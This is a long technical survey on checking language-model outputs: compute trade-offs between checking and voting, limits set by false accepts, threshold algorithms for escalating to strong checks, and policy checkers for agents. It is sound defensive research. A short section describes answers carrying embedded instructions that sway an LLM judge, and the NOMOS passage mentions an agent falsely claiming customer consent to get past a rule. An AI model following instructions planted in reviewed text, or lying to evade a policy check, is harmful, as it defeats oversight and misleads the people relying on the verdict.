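The trained checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, producing about twice as much text as the solution contained (λ = 2). Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore took about as much compute as generating 65 solutions without checking them.

On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, checking each solution 32 times matched the accuracy of voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But voting was more accurate when both methods had the same small amount of computation, and checking needed eight times as much to match it. With 128 times the computation, checking beat the best result from voting by 3.8%. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is less likely to be the most common one.

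Singhi and colleagues estimate that, for a large total budget *C*, the best number of solutions grows as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39. By this estimate, a developer with 16 times the budget should generate about five times as many solutions and check each one about three times as often.

The comparison changes when the scorer needs little computation. Montgomery and colleagues used their scorer on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 competition. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time, and a vote among 32 attempts was right 66.6% of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than voting, at 60.8%, because among so many attempts a wrong one is likely to get a very high score by chance. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total, gave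 68.8% and took 2% more computation than voting alone.

All these comparisons use tasks with short answers. Voting rarely works for a report or a contract, so there are fewer alternatives to a checker. When there are several criteria, *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) suggests starting with the checks that need little compute and saving the more demanding ones for candidates that still look plausible.

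Iyengar found no fixed division of the budget that worked everywhere. Using one judge call per answer scored within 0.1 points of the best choice on the mathematics problems but 2.6 points below it on GPQA, and using nine calls scored below the best choice on both. His method, which tests the options on a small labelled sample, came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. Sometimes it was better not to check at all. When a coding agent made only one attempt at each issue, discarding the patches that a model checker scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them.

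### The ceiling set by false accepts

A model can also keep generating answers until one passes a checker. With a perfect checker, enough attempts would make this method as reliable as desired. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect checker limits the method's reliability, no matter how much computation is used.

Iyengar gives an exact formula. For a given question, let *a* be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and *w* the probability that it is wrong and passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* attempts is

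*a*/(*a* + *w*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *w*)^*N*).

The first factor is the chance that a passing attempt is correct, which does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

If a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then on a question the model gets right 30% of the time, *a* is 27% and *w* is 14%, so the ceiling is 66%. On a harder question it gets right 5% of the time, *a* is 4.5% and *w* is 19%, so the ceiling is 19%. Ten attempts at the harder question produce a correct answer 18% of the time, a wrong one 75%, and no accepted answer 7%.

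Later attempts go mostly to hard questions, since the easy ones pass early. The more harm a wrong answer does, the fewer attempts are worth making. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming problems, using the original tests as the checker and a larger set of tests to determine whether programs were correct. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number was zero for some weak models.

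They also found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some of these models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Yet the tests caught a larger share of the weaker models' errors. In Iyengar's figures for the same kind of problem, the tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Vicuna's passing programs are still less reliable because it writes so many more wrong programs.

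A detection rate measured on one model's work may therefore be far too high for a better model. Here it fell from 98.5% to 69% with the same tests. Iyengar found that resetting the cut-off for each model removed the difference for checkers that return a score, but pass-or-fail tests have no cut-off to reset. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics, where solutions that passed automatic marking but failed manual review remained a problem at every number of attempts.

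### Text that sways the judge

A judge can also pass a wrong answer because of how the answer is written. LLM judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the writer of an answer could exploit these biases. The answer may also contain instructions for the judge, either written by its author or copied from a web page. The judge receives the rubric and the answer in the same input and may follow instructions from either.

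Developers should treat everything a model reviews as untrusted input. The prompt can mark this text as material to assess, but it may still sway the model. It is also safer if the judging model can only return a verdict. Text that sways it could then get a wrong output accepted, but couldn't make the model send a message or change a file.

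## Deciding when a cheap check is enough

Few organisations can afford a strong check, such as a lawyer's review, for every output. One compromise is to score every output with a weak check and use the strong check only on the doubtful ones. The system accepts an output if its score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and runs the strong check if the score falls in between.

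The idea is older than language models. In *classification with a reject option*, which Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp analysed in 2008, a program that sorts items into categories may decline to classify an item, for a fixed penalty. In later research on *learning to defer*, the program passes the items it declines to a human expert. Kiyani and colleagues replace the expert with the strong check and work out where to set the two thresholds.

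### Deriving the thresholds

They look for the policy that minimises

(share of outputs sent to the strong check) + λ₁ × (false-accept rate) + λ₂ × (false-reject rate),

where λ₁ and λ₂ express how much each kind of mistake matters. Dividing λ₁ by the share of outputs that are wrong gives *a*, the cost of a single false accept. Dividing λ₂ by the share that are correct gives *b*, the cost of a single false reject. Both are in units of one strong check.

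Suppose the weak score *W* is calibrated, so that an output with a score of *W* is correct with probability *W*. Suppose also that accepting a wrong output has a loss of *a*, rejecting a correct one has a loss of *b*, and using the strong check always has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then *a*(1 − *W*) for accepting and *bW* for rejecting. The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each output. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than the strong check if *W* is below 1/*b*, and accepting does if *W* is above 1 − 1/*a*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, the policy rejects below 0.5, accepts above 0.9, and uses the strong check in between.

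These values would fit the invoice company if a clerk's review cost $5, a false accept $50 and a false reject $10:

| Score | Accept | Reject | Clerk's review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $35.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | reject |
| 0.70 | $15.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 | review |
| 0.95 | $2.50 | $9.50 | $5.00 | accept |

This applies the break-even rule to one output at a time. If the review cost $10 instead of $5, it would never be the cheapest choice, and the company would accept records that score above 0.83 and reject the rest.

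### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose 60% of the records are correct and the weak check gives every record a score of 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help separate correct records from incorrect ones. Since 0.6 lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, every record goes to the clerk at $5 each, just as it would without the weak check. The same happens whenever all the scores fall between the thresholds, even if records with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

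Suppose instead that the check is still calibrated but gives 60% of the records a score of 0.95 and the other 40% a score of 0.075. The share of correct records is still 60%, but the company can now accept the first group and reject the second without a review, which lowers the expected cost to $1.80 per record. Kiyani and colleagues call this second property *sharpness*, which is how often the scores come close to 0 or 1. In general, the expected cost per output is the average of the smallest of 1, *a*(1 − *W*) and *bW*, so the weak check saves money only on outputs whose scores fall outside the middle range.

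### Where the score comes from

The weak score can come from any checker that returns a number or from the model that wrote the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the signals from that model into four groups: the probabilities it gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote, the agreement among several of its answers, its internal activations, and its assessment of its own answer when prompted.

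Researchers often rate such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. It needs only one run of the model. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of signal from five open models, using seven sets of mostly short questions. The table gives the AUROC for four of these kinds of signal. The middle column averages all five models, and the last column is for Qwen-3-8B alone.

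| Signal the probe reads | Same set of questions | Different type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt compared with the model's own text | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Variation in activations between layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Highest token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Token probabilities alone were barely better than chance. Activations were much better, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to train a useful probe, but most of the advantage disappeared on other types of task. The probes were also poorly calibrated, and the probabilities from the one with the highest AUROC were off by about 23 percentage points on average. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports much better calibration for probes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

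Companies that sell access to closed models do not usually let customers read the activations. Srey and colleagues partly got around this by running the finished text through an open model and applying the probe to that model's activations. The results were sometimes as good as with the original model's activations, depending on the pair of models.

A probe may also succeed mainly by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to a prediction that already took question difficulty into account, though they helped to tell apart two answers to the same question. Answer length is another sign of difficulty, and it takes almost no compute to measure. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93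 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, where wrong answers tend to be longer, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

### When every sample agrees on a wrong answer

Measuring agreement requires several answers to each question. A common method, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. According to *How Language Models Fail* (2026), this takes five to ten answers per question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single run.

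Over all answers, agreement is a fairly good signal. When Althoubi drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on other benchmarks. But the two-threshold rule skips the strong check when the score is high, so the signal has to work among confident answers, where it can fail. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that the model had given a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. A measure of the spread of token probabilities at the model's final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

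*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which 53 members of a graduate course had collected in sets of 50. For the largest model, gpt-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets on GPQA Diamond. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets, so a system that accepted answers with at least 80% agreement would have accepted almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. Some questions may have a faulty answer key, which would make the true error rate lower.

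Newer models have this problem too. In a smaller test with 48 of the questions and ten answers to each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29% on 48 questions. Shuffling the options between samples would expose some of this false agreement.

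Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes nothing else about the model. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical rose in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. But the models also made fewer errors with reasoning on.

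Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detection method, and all of them had clear difficulty detecting errors that a model repeated in every sample. These errors were at least as common in larger models. A probe that also used a second model's activations detected more of them.

The meaning of a score also changes between models, and even between settings of the same model. Althoubi fitted a formula to combine six signals, and in it a high probability for the answer token counted in favour of Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. A formula fitted to Gemma-3 models still ranked the answers of Olmo-3 models fairly well, but its probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a formula fitted to Olmo-3. The formula 1 − 1/*a* is therefore unsafe to use with an untested score.

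### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), avoids the need for calibration by learning the thresholds as outputs arrive. The user chooses a maximum false-accept rate α and a maximum false-reject rate β. For each output, the system does the following:

1. It runs the weak check to get a score *W*.
2. If *W* lies between the thresholds, it runs the strong check and follows the verdict.
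3. If *W* is above the upper threshold, it normally accepts the output, and if *W* is below the lower one, it normally rejects it. In a small random share of both cases, it runs the strong check instead and follows that verdict.
4. After any strong check, it adjusts the thresholds.

The upper threshold *τ* moves only if the strong check finds that the output is wrong. The new value is

*τ* + *η*(*I* − α)/*q*.

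Here *I* is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, *η* sets the step size, and *q* is the probability that this output would get a strong check. This probability is 1 in the middle range and equals the rate of random checks elsewhere.

Suppose α is 5%, *η* is 0.01, and the system checks a random 10% of confident cases (*q* = 0.1). Each wrong output in the middle range lowers the threshold by 0.0005, so the system accepts slightly more. Each wrong output that a random check finds above the threshold raises it by 0.095. This increase is larger partly because the system finds only about one in ten such errors, and dividing by *q* compensates for the ones it misses. Averaged over all wrong outputs above the threshold, found or not, the increase is 0.0095 each, which is 19 times the decrease for a wrong output in the middle range. The increases and decreases therefore balance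 when one in twenty wrong outputs scores above the threshold, which is the 5% target.

The lower threshold works the same way in reverse. It moves only when the strong check finds an output correct, and it settles where a share β of correct outputs fall below it. The algorithm also keeps the thresholds from crossing.

The random checks show when the thresholds need correcting. If the upper threshold started at 0.3 and nearly every output scored above it, a system without random checks would accept nearly everything and never detect the errors in what it accepted.

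### How strong the guarantee is

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-accept rate is at most α plus a margin of

(1 + 2*η*/*q*)/(*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*),

where *N* is the number of wrong outputs so far and *q* is now the lowest rate of random checks. The same bound holds for false rejects, with β in place of α and *N* counting correct outputs. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak score. A poor score leads to more strong checks, but the bound still holds.

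But the margin can be large. With the settings in the example and δ = 5%, it is 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs, 11 points after 10,000 and 3 points after 100,000. If 5% of a company's outputs were wrong, it would need to process 200,000 records to collect 10,000 wrong outputs. More random checks would reduce the margin but cost more.

In Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, the error rates were much closer to their targets than the bound requires. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%.

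### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 Sudoku grids one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that each digit was correct, and the strong check was a program that compared the digit with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
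| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With the strictest targets in the table, SSV solved almost as many puzzles as the full strong check and used 46% fewer strong checks. It made 5.19 weak checks per puzzle to avoid 2.45 strong ones, so it saves money only if a weak check costs less than about 47% as much as a strong one. The strong check in this experiment was a simple comparison that cost almost nothing, so the saving is relevant only as a model of cases where strong checks are expensive, such as expert review.

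The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. SSV used 29% fewer strong checks than the full strong check (2 per problem instead of 2.8), but it solved 60% of the problems instead of 63.5%. The weak score was less sharp on these problems. Its average distance from 0.5 was 0.36 out of a possible 0.5, compared with 0.47 on the easiest of the three levels tested. Its AUROC was also lower, at 0.74 compared with 0.88.

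### Choosing among several weak checks

A small model may be good enough to check easy questions but not hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend SSV to a choice of several weak checkers. Their algorithm, OMVV, keeps separate thresholds for each checker and picks one at random for each answer, with probabilities that it adjusts as it learns. Each checker's loss is

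λ(*s* − *g*)² + (1 − λ)*c*,

where *s* is its score, *g* is 1 if the strong check finds the answer correct and 0 if not, *c* is the cost of running the checker, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. Checkers with lower losses get picked more often. The algorithm sees a checker's score only when it picks that checker, and sees *g* only when it runs the strong check, so it again corrects for how likely each observation was. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that its expected total loss exceeds that of the best single checker by an amount that grows only as the square root of the number of answers.

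The test used two small checkers, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 relative to 1 for a strong check. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem. Each cell in the table gives the results for SSV with the 1.5B checker, SSV with the 3B checker, and OMVV, in that order. The target for false accepts was 20%.

| Task | Problems solved (%) | False-accept rate (%) | Cost per answer |
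|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.8 / 69.8 / 73.3 | 77 / 58 / 16 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0 / 72.5 / 85.5 | 56 / 84 / 18 | 0.37 / 0.40 / 0.37 |
| Trivia | 80.3 / 80.5 / 83.3 | 40 / 33 / 20 | 0.29 / 0.34 / 0.28 |
| Algebra | 92.7 / 93.8 / 96.7 | 48 / 26 / 14 | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.26 |

OMVV solved the most problems at the lowest cost on all four tasks. On MATH, it picked the cheaper checker with 55% probability for easy problems and 19% for hard ones, even though it had no difficulty labels.

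The improvement may not come mainly from the choice of checker. OMVV also combines each checker's score with the agreement among the five answers, but the SSV runs used for comparison apparently did not. Including agreement probably made a large difference on MATH, where the two checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. A fairer comparison would combine SSV's scores with agreement in the same way.

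If one of OMVV's random checks shows that a confidently accepted answer is wrong, OMVV adjusts its thresholds but still accepts the answer. In any real use, it is better to follow the strong verdict, as SSV does.

With a single checker, SSV missed the 20% target on every task, with false-accept rates from 26% to 84%. The theorem allows this because the runs were short, with 200 to 600 problems each. With the settings in the earlier example, the bound after 300 wrong answers would be above 100%, so it would not rule out any rate. A company adopting SSV should therefore not rely on the target rates until it has measured the actual rates over a long run.

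### Errors that gather in one place

The guarantee limits disagreement with the strong check, so it is only as good as that check. Ding simulated a system that passed questions from smaller GPT-4.1 models to larger ones when agreement was low. The system got at most 36% of the questions right, while the middle model alone got 40%. The largest model, which received the system's hardest questions, got only 33% right alone.

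Even with a perfect strong check, the guarantee covers only the average over all outputs. Suppose the invoice company has 1,000 wrong records, 900 from printed invoices and 100 from handwritten ones. If the system accepts 10 of the printed-invoice records and 40 of the handwritten-invoice records, its false-accept rate is 5% overall but 40% for handwritten invoices. SSV cannot detect this difference because its decisions depend only on the score. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest future work on thresholds that depend on the question and the answer.

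An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the system has accepted 500 of 10,000 wrong records, and a supplier then introduces a new invoice format. If it accepts 90 of the next 100 wrong records, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.8%. The company would notice sooner if it tracked the results of recent random checks separately.

Setting separate thresholds for each type of output would address the first problem, but the company would have fewer examples from which to learn each set. In the earlier example, the margin was 11 percentage points after 10,000 wrong outputs. If those outputs were divided equally among ten types, the margin for each type would be 43 points. It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for only a few types, those whose errors do the most harm or on which the weak score is known to be unreliable. If a type is too rare to provide enough examples,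 the company can send all outputs of that type to the strong check, whatever their scores.

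## Checks that run while the model is still writing

A check on a finished answer often comes long after the mistake. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), the model Qwen3-30B took about 3,300 tokens to answer each mathematics problem. If it makes a mistake after 500 tokens, it writes another 2,800 before the check runs, and all of them may depend on the mistake. A checker that tests each step as it appears can stop the model within a few words of the mistake. It can also point to the faulty line, and Tyen and colleagues found that models correct their mistakes much better when given their location.

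A checker that runs while the model is writing has to keep up with it and find something testable in unfinished text. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) describes a system in which a second language model checks and rewrites each part of an answer while the first model keeps writing. The quality of the final answer depended mainly on the checking model and was about the same whichever model wrote the draft. Unlike ordinary code, a second model needs graphics processors, the chips that language models run on, so it may compete with the first for capacity.

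### Testing equations as they appear

Elimelech and colleagues' checker tests the equations in a model's working. It scans the text as the model writes and picks out each finished equation. It skips definitions, such as *u* = *x* + 3, and equations with different symbols on the two sides, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, because these are usually there to be solved. For the rest, it replaces the symbols with sample numbers and compares the two sides. For example, if the model writes (*x* + 3)² = *x*² + 9 partway through a solution, then at *x* = 2 the left side is 25 and the right side is 13, so the equation fails.

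The program runs on an ordinary processor while the model keeps writing, so equations that pass cause no delay. When one fails, the program stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line, and adds a short correction worded as if the model had written it. The correction begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two values that disagree, and introduces another try at the step, but it does not include the right result. The program steps in at most three times per question and ignores equations it cannot evaluate in time.

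The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems of easy to intermediate difficulty, with five attempts at each.

| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without checks | 62.4% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| Correct with checks | 68.0% | 24.8% | 48.2% |
| Extra tokens | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Answers interrupted at least once | 53.1% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in points | 10.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

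Each check took about 25 milliseconds of processor time. The program deleted only 1 to 16 tokens on average, so most of the extra tokens came from redoing the faulty steps.

All of the measurable gain came from flagged answers. The researchers ran the checker on the unchecked models' finished answers to see which it would have flagged. With the checker running, accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher among flagged answers and about the same among the others. The overall gain is therefore roughly the gain on flagged answers multiplied by their share of all answers. For Qwen3-30B, that is 10.2 × 0.53, or 5.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained little mainly because the checker flagged only about a fifth of its answers, although more than three quarters of them were wrong.

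The checker found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It tests each equation without looking at the problem or the lines before it, so it misses misread questions, poor strategies, mistakes in prose, and correct calculations that start from a wrong premise. Ignoring the context also causes false alarms. If a problem states that *x* is positive, then √(*x*²) = *x* is correct, but the equation fails at *x* = −2.

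An answer flagged partway through can still end correctly. The checker would have flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, but only 38% of them were wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers contained a flagged line and still ended correctly. In those cases, either the flag was a false alarm or the model recovered without help.

Of the wrong answers with a detected fault, 21% to 51% were corrected when the model tried the problem again with the checker running. This probably overstates the repairs, because some wrong answers come out right on another attempt anyway, and some right answers go wrong. Wrong answers fell by a net 2% for Qwen3-4B, 5% for Gemma and 15% for Qwen3-30B. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it solved on only some attempts. The checker adds no knowledge, so it helps most where the model can solve the problem but makes an avoidable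 mistake. Some of the gain may also come from the word "Wait", which Tsui found makes models correct themselves even without a checker. The experiment did not compare the checker with random interruptions.

*SymStep* (2026) applies a similar idea to logic puzzles, but the model has to write each deduction, such as Alice having the colour red, in a fixed form. A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities and reports a contradiction if a deduction leaves someone with none. A made-up deduction still passes if it is consistent with everything accepted so far.

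### Asking a copy of the model for its progress

Most reasoning contains neither equations nor deductions in a fixed form. The system in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) extracts something testable from it by questioning a copy of the model while the original keeps writing. At regular intervals, the system gives the copy the text so far and prompts it for the current state of the work in a fixed format. For a puzzle about who lives in which house, the state lists the people and features the model has already placed. Code then compares this list with the clues.

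If the code finds a violation, the system discards whatever the original model has written since that point, adds the feedback, and lets it continue from there. Once the model has used up five corrections, the system returns no solution. If the list lacks a value that the code needs, the code gives no verdict and the model carries on. The copy could also report the state wrongly, which might hide an error or cause a false alarm, but this was rare in the tests. On maze problems, 5 of about 12,000 reported states were wrong and 15 were missing.

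Bhat and colleagues also ran the same checkers on final answers only, to find out how much the early checks add. Both versions could restart if the final answer failed, up to four attempts in total. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the tokens used as a percentage of those used in a single unchecked attempt.

| Task | Check on the final answer only | Checks during writing as well |
|---|---|---|
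| Mazes | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) |
| Questions about a map | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) |
| Writing programs in Lean | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) |
| Game of 24 | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) |

The maze and map questions are multiple-choice. The final check used no extra tokens on them, so it must rarely, if ever, have triggered a second attempt, and accuracy was almost the same as with no check. A checker can test very little in a single-letter answer, but it can test whether each move through the maze is right.

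In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and a short program can fully check any answer. Accuracy was therefore the same with and without early checks, but the early checks cut the number of tokens by about a third. Part of the saving came from stopping the model once it had a valid answer. Early checks thus improve accuracy mainly when the final answer is hard to test, though they may still save computation when it is easy.

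### Turning a written policy into checkers

Puzzles come with exact rules, but a company's rules are usually in a document written for its staff. Bhat and colleagues give this document to a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, which writes a function for each rule and lists the actions that should trigger it. For example, a shop's policy may require refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Whenever the agent tries to issue a refund, the function for this rule compares the destination with the payment record.

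The model can make mistakes in these functions, so in one version of the system it writes a formal statement of each rule in Lean, a function that tests the rule, and a proof that the function returns "true" exactly when the statement holds. Lean checks the proof. A person also compared the formal statement of each of the 20 rules in a telecom company's policy with the original sentence and found no mismatches. Generating the checkers for that policy cost about $2.

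The policy comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The researchers tested the checkers on its 114 telecom tasks, with a Qwen3-30B reasoning model as the agent and the customer's information available from the start.

| Checks | Tasks completed | Tokens compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| From the policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| From the policy and past runs | 71.1% | 97% |
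| From the policy, past runs and the request | 87.7% | 97% |

The policy alone added 10 points, and the larger gains came from knowledge it did not contain. To get the checks from past runs, the researchers ran the agent on 10 training tasks and looked for rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy omitted or misstated. For instance, the policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. These checks added 29 points. A company could learn its own unwritten rules the same way, but some of the gain here comes from fitting the agent to the benchmark's scoring.

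For the last set of checks, a small model reads the customer's request and lists the actions needed to fulfil it. The agent cannot finish until it has carried them out. This added another 17 points. The list gives the agent instructions that the unchecked agent did not have, so some of the gain might have come from the list alone. But these checks did little on their own. Without the others, the agent completed only 38.7% of tasks.

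The full system used slightly fewer tokens than the unchecked agent, probably because the feedback cut short some fruitless reasoning. With the Lean version of the policy checkers, the agent completed 83.8% of the tasks and used 12% more tokens than with no checks.

The same checkers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 71.5% to 94.7%. The method helped much less on VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks without a written policy, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%.

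### When interruptions do more harm than good

Checkers generated from a vague policy tend to block too much. For AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, the policy was a list of general failings, such as calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information. Checkers based on this list raised the agent's safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but lowered its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely from 98.2% to 95.4%. Checks that also took account of each request raised the safety score to 72.3% and lowered helpfulness to 89.3%.

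Bhat and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to find when interruptions help. At each step, a run either complies with the policy or violates it. A compliant run goes wrong at the next step with probability *e*, and a run in violation recovers without help with probability *u*. In the long run, the share of compliant steps settles at *u*/(*u* + *e*), where as many runs recover as go wrong. With *e* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.1, that share is 0.67.

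A checker changes both probabilities. Let *d* be its detection rate and *f* its false-reject rate, both now measured per step. Let *m* be the probability that feedback on a real violation repairs it, and *h* the probability that a false alarm is harmless, meaning that the run still complies afterwards. A compliant run then stays compliant with probability

*a* = (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*) + *f*·*h*,

and a run in violation recovers with probability

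*b* = *d*·*m* + (1 − *d*)·*u*.

Long-run compliance becomes *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). The table compares two invented checkers that both detect 80% of violations.

| | No checker | Good checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant steps that pass (1 − *f*) | – | 98% | 60% |
| Violations repaired after feedback (*m*) | – | 60% | 20% |
| False alarms that are harmless (*h*) | – | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of staying compliant (*a*) | 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.77 |
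| Chance of recovering (*b*) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Long-run compliance | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The poor checker catches most violations and makes recovery more likely, but it leaves compliance lower than with no checker because its false alarms cause too many compliant runs to stop complying. If its feedback repaired 60% of violations instead of 20%, compliance would rise only to 0.68, about the same as with no checker. If 95% of its false alarms were harmless instead of 50%, compliance would reach 0.78. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest milder wording where false alarms are common, such as asking the model to consider a suggestion if appropriate.

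They also estimated the probabilities for two of the telecom rules. The unchecked agent went wrong with probability 0.45 per step and never recovered, while the checker made no mistakes and its feedback always worked. With these values, the formulas predict a long-run compliance of 0 without the checker and 0.69 with it. Measured compliance was higher, at 0.62 and 1.00, because real runs are short. The predicted 0.69 is below 1 even with a perfect checker because the formulas assume that feedback comes only after a violation.

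### Actions that wait for the verdict

Most of the checks in interwhen run in parallel with the model, but an action that changes the outside world, such as a database write, has to wait for the result of its check. Otherwise the agent could pay a refund into the wrong account before the feedback arrives. Looking up a record changes nothing, so it can go ahead without waiting.

Even a single rule of this kind can help. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that cannot change any record until it has verified the customer's identity. Without the rule, 4.3% of the agent's changes came before verification, and with the rule none of 467 did. The agent completed 49.0% of its tasks with the rule and 46.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

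Many rules are harder to check because they depend on the conversation. An airline's agent must get the customer's agreement before booking a flight, but the booking command is the same whether or not the customer agreed, so a checker that sees only the command can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

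One study tested an existing set of code-based guards that have access to the command but not the conversation. Without the guards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of 50 airline tasks in all four attempts. With them, it completed 58%. It gained one task in which it should refuse the customer's request but lost eight in which it should make a change.

Kang and colleagues' own checker is a language model that reads the whole conversation before each change. If it blocks the change, it identifies the missing step for the agent. With this checker, Sonnet succeeded on 78% of tasks, three more tasks than with no checker. The checker blocked 37% of attempted changes, while the guards blocked 79%. On tasks that required a change, the checker added an average of 1.7 turns to the conversation, and the guards added 3.9. Its main disadvantage is that every change needs another model call.

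Code can also take account of the conversation if it records what has happened. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a policy into rules about recorded facts, such as whether the customer has confirmed a change. Only tool results and the customer's messages can add facts, so the agent cannot get past a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. Each decision takes microseconds. Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard, built for comparison, made the simulations take 74% longer.

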